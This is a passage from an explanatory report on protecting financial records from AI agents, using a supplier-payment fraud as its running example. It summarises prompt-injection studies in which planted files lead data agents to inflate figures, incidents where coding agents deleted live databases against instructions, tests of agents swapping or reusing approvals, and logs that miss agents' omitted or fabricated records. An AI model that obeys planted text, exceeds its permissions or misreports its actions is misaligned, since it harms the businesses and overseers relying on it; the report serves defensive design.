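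The agents often followed a document when it conflicted with the database. In one of the paper's examples, a column comment specifies using revenue figures as stored, but the agent follows a planted file's instruction to multiply them by 1.5 and reports the inflated total. False facts inside the database worked less well, partly because agents often didn't read the fields that contained them. Instructions stored in the database have the same limitation, since a planted row has no effect if no agent retrieves it.

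Changing the model made some attacks less successful and others more so, but did not remove the risk. In tests of the open-source system DB-GPT with four models, the contradictory document succeeded in 52% of attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 but in only 8–12% with Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Planted SQL succeeded in 24% of attacks with DeepSeek, but two of the other models did worse, at 44% for Sonnet and 48% for GPT-5.2.

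Wang and colleagues did not measure how often an attack altered stored rows, but a manipulated agent's wrong answer can still end up in a database. If an employee asks a data agent what the company owes a supplier and enters the wrong figure in the ledger, the attacker doesn't need write access to the ledger.

### Corruption without an attacker

Agents also damage records when nobody has manipulated them. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS and its backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies, and some of them could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect a car. According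 to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was trying to fix a login problem and used a token with far broader access than its purpose required. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the past few months' data, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reported that it got its data back two days later. *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of agents by Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), includes a scenario in which a developer asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid command but leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so the command also cancels bookings that customers have paid for. The payment software then tries to issue refunds, and the revenue reports are wrong.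 The researchers rated the likelihood as moderate and the impact as high, based on their own judgment rather than observed cases.

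## Restricting and approving changes to financial records

In the *MATRA* scenario, a faulty command cancelled paid bookings because the agent's database account could change any booking. A database checks every command against the account's permissions and the rules set in the database, whether an employee, an ordinary program or a misled model wrote it. A company can therefore enforce some of its limits in the database, where they also apply to commands that don't pass through a policy gate.

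### Limits inside the database

A role is a named set of permissions that a database gives to an account. An agent that only answers questions about suppliers needs a read-only role. With that role, the database itself would have rejected the write commands that got past the PostgreSQL server TrendAI examined.

The payables agent needs write access to only part of the database. Row-level security limits which rows a database account can reach, and column permissions limit which fields it can change. If the company lets the agent update a supplier's phone number and address but not its bank account number, the edit requested in the thief's e-mail fails. The agent must also lack permission to create suppliers, or the e-mail could lead it to enter the same supplier again with the thief's bank account number.

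A stored procedure is a small program kept in the database that other programs run by name. If the agent can run a few procedures but can't write its own SQL, the model supplies only the values. For example, a procedure that cancels old unpaid bookings always includes the "unpaid" condition because a programmer wrote it into the procedure. Such procedures often run with their owner's permissions, so the agent needs no write access to the tables. That makes the procedure a deputy like Hardy's compiler, so it has to check what its caller is allowed to do. A procedure that pastes its values into a new SQL command is again vulnerable to SQL injection.

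Integrity constraints are rules that the database applies to every write. They can require that an amount be positive, that each payment refer to an existing invoice, or that no supplier have two invoices with the same number. A constraint can also apply ScopeGate's money ceiling to payments that bypass the gate.

The most useful constraint against the payables fraud uses a second table of each supplier's verified accounts, which the agent can't change. The database accepts an account number in the supplier table only if the second table has it for that supplier. It would reject the thief's number, and also the number of a different verified supplier, which ScopeGate's list would let through. As with that list, an employee has to add each honest supplier's new account.

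### An invoice in double entry

Accounting has its own integrity constraint, which is centuries older than databases. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction appears at least twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another, and the two sides must be equal. When the 12,400-euro invoice arrives, the company debits 12,400 to an expense account and credits 12,400 to accounts payable, which records what it owes its suppliers. If $d_i$ are the debits in a transaction and $c_j$ the credits, the rule is

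$$\sum_i d_i = \sum_j c_j$$

Here is what the rule does with three different changes to the records:

| Change | Debits | Credits | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One side becomes 21,400 | 12,400 | 21,400 | 9,000 | Rejected |
| Both sides become 21,400 | 21,400 | 21,400 | 0 | Accepted |
| The supplier's bank account number changes | 12,400 | 12,400 | 0 | Accepted |

The first change looks like a typing error because it swaps two neighboring digits. Such a swap always changes the number by a multiple of 9, which is how bookkeepers recognize the mistake. The database has to check that debits equal credits when the whole transaction is complete, because the books are briefly unequal after the first entry. A constraint on a single row can't compare two entries, so the usual solution is a procedure that writes both together and checks the sums.

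The company can catch the second change by comparing the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record. The third change is the fraud, and arithmetic checks won't find it because it alters an account number, and the ledger balances regardless of who receives the money.

### The Clark-Wilson model

In 1987 the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Military security was mostly about keeping secrets, they argued, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. Their model turns the practices of a well-run accounts office into rules for a computer system. Its terms apply to the payables agent as follows:

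| Clark and Wilson's term | Meaning | In the payables office |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained data items | Data whose correctness the company must protect | The ledger, the payment schedule, suppliers' account numbers and the list of verified accounts |
| Unconstrained data items | All other data, including whatever users type | The supplier's e-mail, the invoice file and everything the model writes |
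| Transformation procedures | The only programs that may change constrained data, each certified to turn valid data into valid data | Booking an invoice, proposing an account change, approving the change, releasing a payment |
| Integrity verification procedures | Checks that the constrained data is valid at the time they run | Adding up the ledger, and comparing each supplier's account with the record of its verification |
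| Separation of duties | Different people handle different parts of a transaction | The agent proposes an account change, and an employee approves it |

The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data and refuses everything else. Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. An agent that can write code must therefore be unable to edit the procedures it uses or the list of who may approve what.

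The procedures can also impose finer limits than the system's own permissions. *Understanding Modern Banking Ledgers through Blockchain Technologies* (2015) gives the example of double entry, which a procedure can enforce by making sure that any amount taken from one account is added to another.

One of the model's rules covers the payables e-mail almost exactly. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must, for every possible value, either turn it into valid constrained data or reject it. A procedure can check the format of an account number this way but not who owns the account, because the thief's number is as well formed as the supplier's. The agent's procedure should therefore only store the new number as a proposal, which no payment can use. A different procedure, which the agent can't run, should make it the supplier's account after an employee has confirmed the change by calling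 the supplier on a phone number the company already had.

Kenneth Biba's older integrity model is stricter. It lets users read only data at or above their own integrity level and write only data at or below it. No single level would let the agent both read a stranger's e-mail and write to the ledger, so it could not do the payables job. Clark and Wilson allow the job as long as the data passes through a certified procedure on the way to the ledger.

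*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) applies the same ideas to an agent's memory. It requires at least two independent principals for the authority to act, and they count as independent only if they use separate authenticated channels or belong to separate organizations. Under that rule, a second e-mail from the thief would not confirm the first, even if the sender's address looked different.

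### Rules about where a value came from

Permissions determine who may change a record, and integrity constraints determine what it may contain afterward. Neither directly specifies which other records a new value must come from. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, proposed Data Flow Control, in which the database enforces rules about the sources of new values.

The method builds on provenance as database researchers define it, an expression that shows which rows produced a result. Suppose a program creates one payment for two invoices, $i_1$ of 12,400 euros and $i_2$ of 3,100, and takes the account number from the supplier's row $v$ in the list of verified accounts. The provenance of the payment $p$ is

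$$\mathcal{P}(p) = i_1 \cdot v + i_2 \cdot v$$

Multiplication means that the rows were combined, and addition means that several combinations contributed. A policy can require that $p$ equal the sum of the invoices, 15,500 euros, that its account number match the one in $v$, and that $v$ and the invoices belong to the same supplier. The database may calculate the payment in a different order, which would give $(i_1 + i_2) \cdot v$. Data Flow Control always uses the fully expanded form, so a policy's result doesn't depend on how the database ran the command.

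*Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) develops the idea with an agent that prepares tax returns. One policy accepts a business expense only if it comes from a real receipt with the same number, which stops the agent from inventing a purchase. Another limits meal deductions to 50%. A policy can also compare the old and new versions of a row, so that a purchase order moves from "created" to "approved" only if the approver is in the table of managers.

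In the payables case, a policy could require every payment to draw on the list of verified accounts. If the agent typed the thief's account number directly into its command, the database would reject the payment because no row from the list contributed to it. A false entry in the list could still let a bad payment through, just as the tax agent could still claim an expense if somebody had entered a false receipt.

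Recording full provenance can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Summers and Wu avoid this by rewriting each command so that the database checks the policy while it does the ordinary work. This added almost no time on average across five database systems. In another test, 1,000 updates moved records between stages, and 30% of the moves broke the rules. Data Flow Control and GPT-5.2 both judged every update correctly, but Data Flow Control was about 100 times faster. The rules were simple enough to fit in a short prompt, so the test is better evidence about speed than accuracy.

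These checks cover one database command at a time. An agent usually reads the e-mail in one step and writes to the database in another, with a language model in between, and the database can't trace a value through the model. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath et al., 2026) extends the method to all of an agent's tools. Its software records everything the agent reads and does as rows in tables, and treats each tool call as a proposed new row. Before the tool runs, a policy can compare the values in the call with the records they should have come from. A policy could, for example, let a shopping agent reordering a shirt put a product in the cart only if the product number matches the shirt in the user's order history.

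When a call fails the check, the software reports which rule it broke and where an acceptable value could come from. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents meet planted instructions during longer tasks, almost no attacks succeeded with any version of the system. Compared with no defense, ending the task at the first violation lowered the share of tasks completed by 36.2 percentage points, and a vague warning lowered it by 10.5 points, while the specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%. None of the nine other defenses tested with Qwen3 235B combined so few successful attacks with so many completed tasks.

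The attacks on AgentDyn all used one fixed style of planted text, and ASPIRE's results show that a fixed attack may reveal little about what an inventive attacker could do. A language model also wrote most of the policies. The more serious problem for the payables office is that AgentDyn sometimes puts the attack in the same document as information the agent needs. The agent then has no trustworthy source, so Summers and colleagues have a language model judge whether the text contains instructions aimed at the agent. A request to update a supplier's account has the same problem, because the new account number has to come from outside the company.

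### Telling a model to ask first

When rules can't settle a case, someone has to decide, and the simplest arrangement is to instruct the model to seek approval before it does anything dangerous. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this instruction on Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each of which judged 150 requests five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of the plainly dangerous operations, including deleting protected files and changing system settings.

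That figure counts a request for confirmation as permission, because Jing assumes that nobody else is present and that the agent would approve its own request. By this count, GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers. A person asked to confirm might have stopped some of the operations. The models were also inconsistent. At the setting that should vary their answers least, all five answers to a request agreed in only 49–71% of cases, depending on the model.

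Jing then tested a design that takes the decision away from the model. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or sends it to a person. An executor runs only cleared actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The main test used 117 dangerous commands, disguised in ways that might get past a filter, and counted an attack as successful if the design permitted the command. With no controls, 98.3% succeeded. A gate that checked the text of commands reduced this to 43.6%, and the full set of controls reduced it to 30.8%. Adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits where a command can write however the attacker phrases it, reduced it to 7.7%.

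The finished design also refused 6 of 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had approved all six, but they needed to write to locations the sandbox blocked. Aligning the two sets of limits might prevent many of these refusals. With only 54 tasks, the underlying rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the commands against the real one, 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect, or 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, since none of those five was among the commands the simulation had predicted would work. Jing did the study alone on one Windows computer, and the dangerous operations involved files and system settings, not payments, so the percentages may not carry over to a ledger. The faults Jing found in the approval mechanism are more likely to apply elsewhere, because they don't depend on what the agent was trying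 to do.

### Approving one exact payment, once

In the first version of Jing's system, an approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless file, replace its contents and run the new version. In a test of seven variations of this attack, two deleted a bait file Jing had planted. After Jing tied the approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven ran. Across 31 attacks on the approval process, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

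In an earlier version, an approval also remained valid after its first use, so an agent could reuse it. The system blocked only 77.8% of such attempts. After Jing made each approval work only once, it blocked all of them. The program that carries out the action now marks the approval as used. Previously, a fault in a later step could have left the approval available.

For a payment, the software first writes the details in a fixed order and format, including the amount, currency, payee's account, invoice and expiry time. It then computes a digest $h$ of this record and adds a one-time number $n$. If Maria approves, her approval covers $h$ and $n$. Let $x'$ be the payment that the bank connection is about to send, $H$ the digest function, $U$ the set of numbers already used, $t$ the current time and $T$ the expiry time. The payment may go out only if

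$$H(x') = h, \quad n \notin U \quad \text{and} \quad t < T$$

If the agent changes the amount or the account after Maria has approved the payment, the digests no longer match. If it sends the payment again, $n$ is already in $U$.

A subtler mistake is to put the supplier's number in the record instead of the account number. Maria might approve 12,400 euros for supplier 17, and the agent could then edit the account in supplier 17's row. The approved text would be unchanged, but the money would go to the thief. The record must contain the account number itself, or the approval must also cover the state of the supplier table. Santos-Grueiro includes a trusted snapshot of the target system and a one-time number in the record that the gate checks.

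*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes similar failures that involve no AI. A company can release a transfer to an account that changed after somebody approved the invoice, and two managers can approve payments on a screen that doesn't match the file sent to the bank. Two requests that arrive at the same moment can also exceed a spending limit, because each is checked against the same unspent balance. The paper proposes reserving the money before issuing the one-time credential, so that less is available to the second request. It comes from ChainIT, which sells such a system, and it specifies a design without testing it.

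### The European payment code

European law has required something similar for online payments for years. When a customer confirms a payment with two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint, the process generates an authentication code. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank may accept that code only once. The code must be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to, and changing either makes it invalid. The bank must also make the customer aware of both and protect the information on the screen against tampering. Payment specialists call this dynamic linking.

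The legal rule is weaker for a batch of payments. The code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees, but the text doesn't mention the amount for each payee. Suppose a batch pays 12,400 euros to a printer and 2,000 to a cleaning company. If the agent swapped the two amounts after approval, the total and the payees would stay the same, so the code could remain valid. The cleaning company would gain from the swap, though an outside thief wouldn't. A company that approves its agent's batches should use a digest that covers every line.

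Batches are also hard for a person to check before approving them. One file might contain thousands of different account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA).

### Hurried and deceived people

Summers and colleagues warn that people who are asked to verify every action develop request fatigue and stop paying proper attention. Suppose the company pays 400 invoices a month and three suppliers change banks. If Maria has to approve all 400 payments, she will get used to doing so, and a fraudulent one will look like the rest. If the software asks her only about the three account changes, she has time to call each supplier. The software should send people few requests, about facts that the database can't check.

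A misled model might describe a thief's change to a supplier's account details as a routine update that the supplier has confirmed. The approval screen should show the old account, the new account and the address the request came from, all taken from the company's own records, instead of the agent's summary, which the attacker could use to influence the approver.

An accurate screen doesn't help if the approver believes the e-mail. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes another system for carrying security controls through an agent's work, lists among its limitations that a person can approve a misleading request and a trusted tool can return false data. If Maria approves the thief's account, the digest ensures that the company pays exactly that account. Jing also notes that people are persuadable and did not test a person's decisions, so the 7.7% doesn't measure how often an agent could persuade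 someone to approve a request.

Banks can check a payee's details against records that neither the agent nor the thief controls. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026), payment providers in the euro area have had to offer a name check on euro transfers since October 9, 2025, and those elsewhere in the EU must do so by July 9, 2027. The check compares the payee's name with the name on the account. If the payables software sends the supplier's name with the thief's account number, the check should show a mismatch, unless the thief has opened an account under a very similar name. When the names don't match, the software should stop the payment and alert an employee, because a thief could use an e-mail to persuade the agent to ignore a warning that only the agent sees.

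A new EU regulation would extend the check to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029. The European Parliament has scheduled its vote for December 14, 2026. The regulation would also entitle consumers to a refund when a fraudster poses as their bank, but a company that paid a false supplier would not qualify.

### Agents that approve one another

If human reviewers are slow and tire easily, a company might have a second agent approve what the first proposes. Jing cites Microsoft's guidance on agents, which gives a financial services example where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. But Jing also quotes an industry analysis warning that agents can get around the rule against approving their own requests by "routing through each other."

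Separation of duties works among employees because fraud requires two dishonest people, who have to find and trust each other. Two agents that run the same model and read the same e-mail are likely to make the same mistake without colluding. Models also tend to trust other agents, as Lupinacci and colleagues' malware tests showed, and the automatic reviewer in He and colleagues' experiment approved a risky action because it inferred that the user wanted it. Jing's tests did not include agents that work together to defeat the controls, so they don't measure how much protection a second agent adds.

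A second agent is more useful if it has its own credential, takes no messages from the first and never sees the e-mail. It could receive only the proposed payment, the invoice and the list of verified accounts, and check that they agree. The thief would then have almost no way to reach it, but a database constraint can make the same comparison without a model. The second agent would still need outside information to judge whether the supplier really changed banks. If it gets that information from the company's inbox, the thief can send it messages as well.

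## Staging, logging and undoing an agent's changes

A policy gate, a human approver or a second agent usually judges one operation at a time, so it can miss harm that appears only when several operations combine. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads the system's logs, which contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary in the staff chat. Each step looks reasonable, because reading the logs is part of the job and the staff expect a message. But if the summary includes the key, the agent has leaked it.

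Better checks on each call don't remove the risk of harmful combinations of permitted calls. The gateway described in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) blocked all seven harmful calls that agents made in a banking test, but the paper lists such combinations among the things the gateway can't prevent.

Chen and colleagues explain the limit much as Buckley and Schroeder de Witt did with the treasury memo. A check has to treat two cases alike if it receives the same input in both. If it receives only the chat message, it can't determine whether an odd string of characters came from a secret file or a public one.

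### Holding a whole task back

Databases have long had transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) extends the idea to agents. An agent's changes become visible only after all required steps and checks succeed. Otherwise, the software undoes or offsets whatever it can.

Cordon, which dates from June 2026, applies this to tool calls. Here is how it would work if the thief's e-mail led the payables agent to change a supplier's account number and pay the 12,400-euro invoice:

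1. Cordon opens a transaction for the task and attaches the agent's tool calls to it. If a tool can't describe what it changes, Cordon rejects the call or records a violation.
2. The agent changes the account number in a shadow copy. If it reads the record again it sees the new number, but the real record still has the old one.
3. The payment goes into an outbox, a list of outgoing actions that Cordon has not yet carried out.
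4. While the agent works, Cordon records the lineage of each result, meaning what it came from. It links the e-mail to the new account number, and that number to the payment.
5. When the agent finishes, Cordon checks the lineage, the pending changes and the outbox together.
6. If the task passes, Cordon commits it, which means that it updates the real record and releases the payment. If the task fails, Cordon aborts it by discarding the shadow copy and canceling the payment.

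Let $T$ be the task, $W$ and $D$ its pending writes and deletions, and $E$ the outgoing actions. $C_t$ stands for what the user wants, what the agent may do and what the company's policy allows at time $t$. The rule for a commit is

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

A task may commit only if it is valid under the current conditions $C_t$, none of its outgoing actions has left yet, and Cordon can still restore everything the task changed. Because $C_t$ is current, a permission Maria withdraws halfway through the task no longer counts.

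Validity depends on a set of policies. Under one policy, untrusted text cannot justify a change to sensitive data unless the whole task passes validation, so a company could write a rule that stops the account change at step 5. The same rule would stop an honest supplier's change, but Cordon can hold that one action for a person to approve. The approver could see both the new account number and the payment that depends on it.

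The prototype makes shadow copies of files but not of database rows. The company would need something equivalent for the supplier table, such as a separate table of proposed changes. Cordon also starts a new transaction for each task, so two tasks that each pay 6,200 euros would go through separate checks unless the policy also counted earlier payments.

### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues ran 45 workflows in which an unprotected agent always did something harmful, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45 before the harm took effect. Versions of earlier defenses stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other 5 only afterward.

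The test set is small, and the researchers built it themselves by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of harm. The harms closely match the rules that Cordon enforces. The researchers also adapted the earlier defenses instead of running the original systems, and each kind of defense faced only five workflows. Even if the 45 workflows were a random sample of real attacks, a system with a perfect score could still miss about 6% of such attacks.

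Cordon did not noticeably reduce the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed on two standard benchmarks. In the harmful workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds when someone approved the risky step, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon. When someone rejected the step, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped sooner.

The researchers also tested recovery in 15 trials based on five scripted failures. Cordon discarded the failed changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control program, took 10.99 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any trial. Cordon is fast because it only has to discard a copy, since the real files haven't changed yet. The result doesn't apply to undoing changes that Cordon has already committed.

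### Effects that software can't take back

No program can make someone forget an e-mail, and a company can't count on getting a payment back once a thief has moved the money. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe a system that treats an agent's actions differently depending on whether it can undo them:

| Kind of effect | Example | While the task runs | If the task fails |
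|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Booking a refundable flight | Atomix carries it out | Atomix compensates for it |
| Bufferable | Writing to a local file | Atomix holds it back | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Sending an e-mail or making a transfer | Atomix holds it back | Atomix never sends it |

Compensation is a later action that offsets an earlier one, such as canceling a hotel room and paying the fee. It doesn't restore the original state, since the hotel has already received the booking and others may have acted on it.

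Atomix also waits to commit until no earlier task can still change the records that the current one used. This prevents an agent from sending a confirmation based on data that another agent is about to correct.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested tasks that included an irreversible message and then failed for one of five reasons, such as a timeout or a broken tool. Without protection, all 500 messages went out even though the tasks failed. With compensation alone, 400 went out, because a sent message can't be recalled. Restarting the agent from a saved state let 200 through, since it sometimes repeated the sending step. Atomix let none through, and it delivered all 500 messages from tasks that succeeded. Two other methods also let none through, but they needed about two to three times as much code for each tool.

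Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the messages as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 messages went out. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions succeed together. If the agent pays two suppliers and the second payment keeps failing, the first has already gone through, and Atomix can only record what happened.

These tests involved faults, not attacks. A payment to the thief can run without a fault, and Atomix would then commit it, because it doesn't check whether an action is a good idea. A company can add its own check just before the commit.

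Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, build the means of undoing a change into each tool. A tool has three parts:

- **Prepare** saves whatever the tool will need to undo its change. Before deleting a database, for example, it copies the structure and all the rows.
- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state.

For the supplier table, the prepare part would save the old account number and the reverse part would write it back. In a test on a system that runs software across many machines, a tool-building agent created 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working reverse part. CoAgent marks sending outside mail and making payments as unrecoverable. When several agents work at once, it refuses these calls from an agent until every agent ahead of it in a fixed order has committed.

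CoAgent is designed to keep agents from interfering with one another, and it deletes the saved information when a session commits. The payables fraud might stay hidden for weeks, so a company that wanted to reverse such changes would have to keep the old values much longer.

Delaying actions that nobody can reverse gives the company time to notice a problem. For example, it could hold the agent's payments until the end of the day and cancel any that an employee questions. But with Atomix, the agent learns only that its message is in the queue, so a task that needs the recipient's answer can't continue until the message has gone out.

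### Logs that show tampering

Undoing a change after it has taken effect requires a reliable record of what the agent did. An attacker who reaches the log can alter it to hide a fraud. A hash-chained log makes such alterations detectable. Each entry carries a hash, a digest like those that identify a skill's files, and that hash also covers the one before it. If $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, then

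$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. In the version that *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes, a program recalculates the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, but a toy function shows the principle. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the last four digits of the supplier's new account number, and keep the last two digits of the result. With a starting value of 11, three account changes give these entries:

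| Entry | Account number ends in | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3312 | 7 × 11 + 3312 = 3389 | 89 |
| 2 | 9045 | 7 × 89 + 9045 = 9668 | 68 |
| 3 | 7760 | 7 × 68 + 7760 = 8236 | 36 |

Account 9045 belongs to the thief, who edits entry 2 to show the supplier's real account, 5270. The hash of entry 2 should now be 93, because 7 × 89 + 5270 = 5893, but the log still has 68. If the thief changes it to 93, entry 3 no longer matches, because 7 × 93 + 7760 = 8411 gives 11 instead of 36. If the thief then changes the hash of entry 3 to 11, the whole chain is consistent again. Only someone who kept a copy of the original final hash, 36, can tell that the log was changed.

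The final hash therefore needs to be stored where the attacker can't reach it. A chain also remains valid if someone cuts entries off the end, so *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI-designed genetic material, recommends storing the number of entries outside the log as well. Someone also has to compare the log with these stored values. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, point out that a log is not tamper-evident if nobody audits it. They arranged the hashes in a tree to make audits more efficient. Proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million events took 3 kilobytes of data, where a simple chain might need 800 megabytes.

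### What a valid chain can't show

The chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the software wrote them. If the thief's e-mail convinces the payables agent that a colleague has verified the new account, the agent may log the verification as a fact, and the chain will preserve that false entry.

A hash-chained log also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its logging system's goals. Some entries disappear by accident when several programs write to the log at once. Two programs may read the same last hash and each add an entry after it, which breaks the chain without any tampering. *enclawed* (2026) avoids this by putting the writes in a queue. In a log without such protection, Jing measured record losses of 9.66% with two simultaneous writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. A file lock reduced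 the loss to zero.

The more general problem is that the agent's own software usually keeps the log. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that in all 16 agent frameworks it examined, only this software wrote the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a test from that work in which 28 records contained planted omissions or fabrications. A hash chain that the software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

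Zhao proposes checking the agent's log against a record that the agent doesn't write, and that record against the log. In one constructed example, a company checks whether a person approved every e-mail with an attachment that its agent sent outside the company. The agent's log is signed, its chain is valid, and it lists three e-mails, but the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person might have sent it from the same account.

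Zhao therefore allows three verdicts on such a claim. The claim is contradicted if the records show one clear violation, and supported if there is evidence that the records cover every e-mail and that each one complied. If necessary records are missing, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, starting in December 2027 for some uses, but Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an individual's draft that has not been adopted as a standard, proposes a standard format for hash-chained agent logs.

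### Finding 12 wrong changes among 3,000

Suppose the payables agent makes 3,000 writes to the company's records in 48 hours, and 12 of them are wrong. Restoring a backup from just before those 48 hours would remove the 12 errors, but also the 2,988 correct writes. It wouldn't reverse payments the bank had already made, so the restored ledger would show paid invoices as unpaid, and the agent might pay them again.

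Correcting only the 12 preserves the other work, but the company has to find them first. If an employee needed two minutes to check each write, checking all 3,000 would take 100 hours. The bank's records, the backup and the recorded lineage can narrow the search:

| Wrong writes | Number | What reveals them |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices marked as paid although no money left the bank | 3 | The bank statement has no matching payment |
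| Payments recorded with the wrong amount | 3 | The bank statement shows a different amount |
| Payments to the thief | 3 | The account number differs from the one in the backup |
| The supplier's account number | 1 | It differs from the one in the backup |
| The supplier's phone number, and a note that a colleague verified the account | 2 | Their lineage leads back to the thief's e-mail |

The company starts with bank reconciliation, which means matching every ledger entry to a line on the bank statement and every line to an entry. This finds the first six errors. It can't find the payments to the thief, because the ledger and the bank statement both show the same amount going to the same account.

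The next step is to compare the accounts that received money with those in the backup. Suppose two suppliers' account numbers differ. An employee calls both suppliers, using the phone numbers in the backup, and learns that only one has changed banks. The other's new account number is therefore false, and the three payments sent to it went to the thief. Adding the false number and those payments brings the total to ten.

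The last two errors involve no money, so they are not on any bank statement. Comparing the whole database with the backup would show them, but mixed in with thousands of legitimate differences. Lineage is a faster way to find them. The company traces the false account number back to the thief's e-mail, then follows the links forward to everything else the e-mail influenced. Suppose there are nine such writes. An employee can read them all in less than 20 minutes and find that six are wrong, including the new phone number and the false note, and three are harmless, such as a record that the e-mail arrived. If the company missed the phone number, the next employee who called to verify a change might reach the thief.

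This works only if the software recorded the lineage as the agent worked. Software often can't tell which parts of a model's context influenced a particular write, so a cautious system links the e-mail to everything the agent did after reading it. If the agent read the e-mail 12 hours before the end and never cleared its context, the system could link it to about 750 writes instead of nine. Lineage can also break when the software summarizes a long context to shorten it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording which identifiers each summary kept and which it dropped. Such records take little storage or time. The same paper cites about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for a hash-chained log, which comes to about 1.5 megabytes and a seventh of a second for all 3,000 writes.

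Once the company has found the 12 writes, it can take the old values from the backup. It has to be careful with any record that someone has legitimately changed since, because restoring the old value would erase that change too. CoAgent handles a similar problem by undoing the later changes from newest to oldest, then reapplying them in the right order. In the ledger, accountants normally add correcting entries instead of deleting the wrong ones, so the history stays complete.

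The three payments to the thief are harder to fix. If they are still in an outbox, the company can cancel them. If they have gone out, it can only ask the bank to try to recover the money, and it still owes the supplier for all three invoices.
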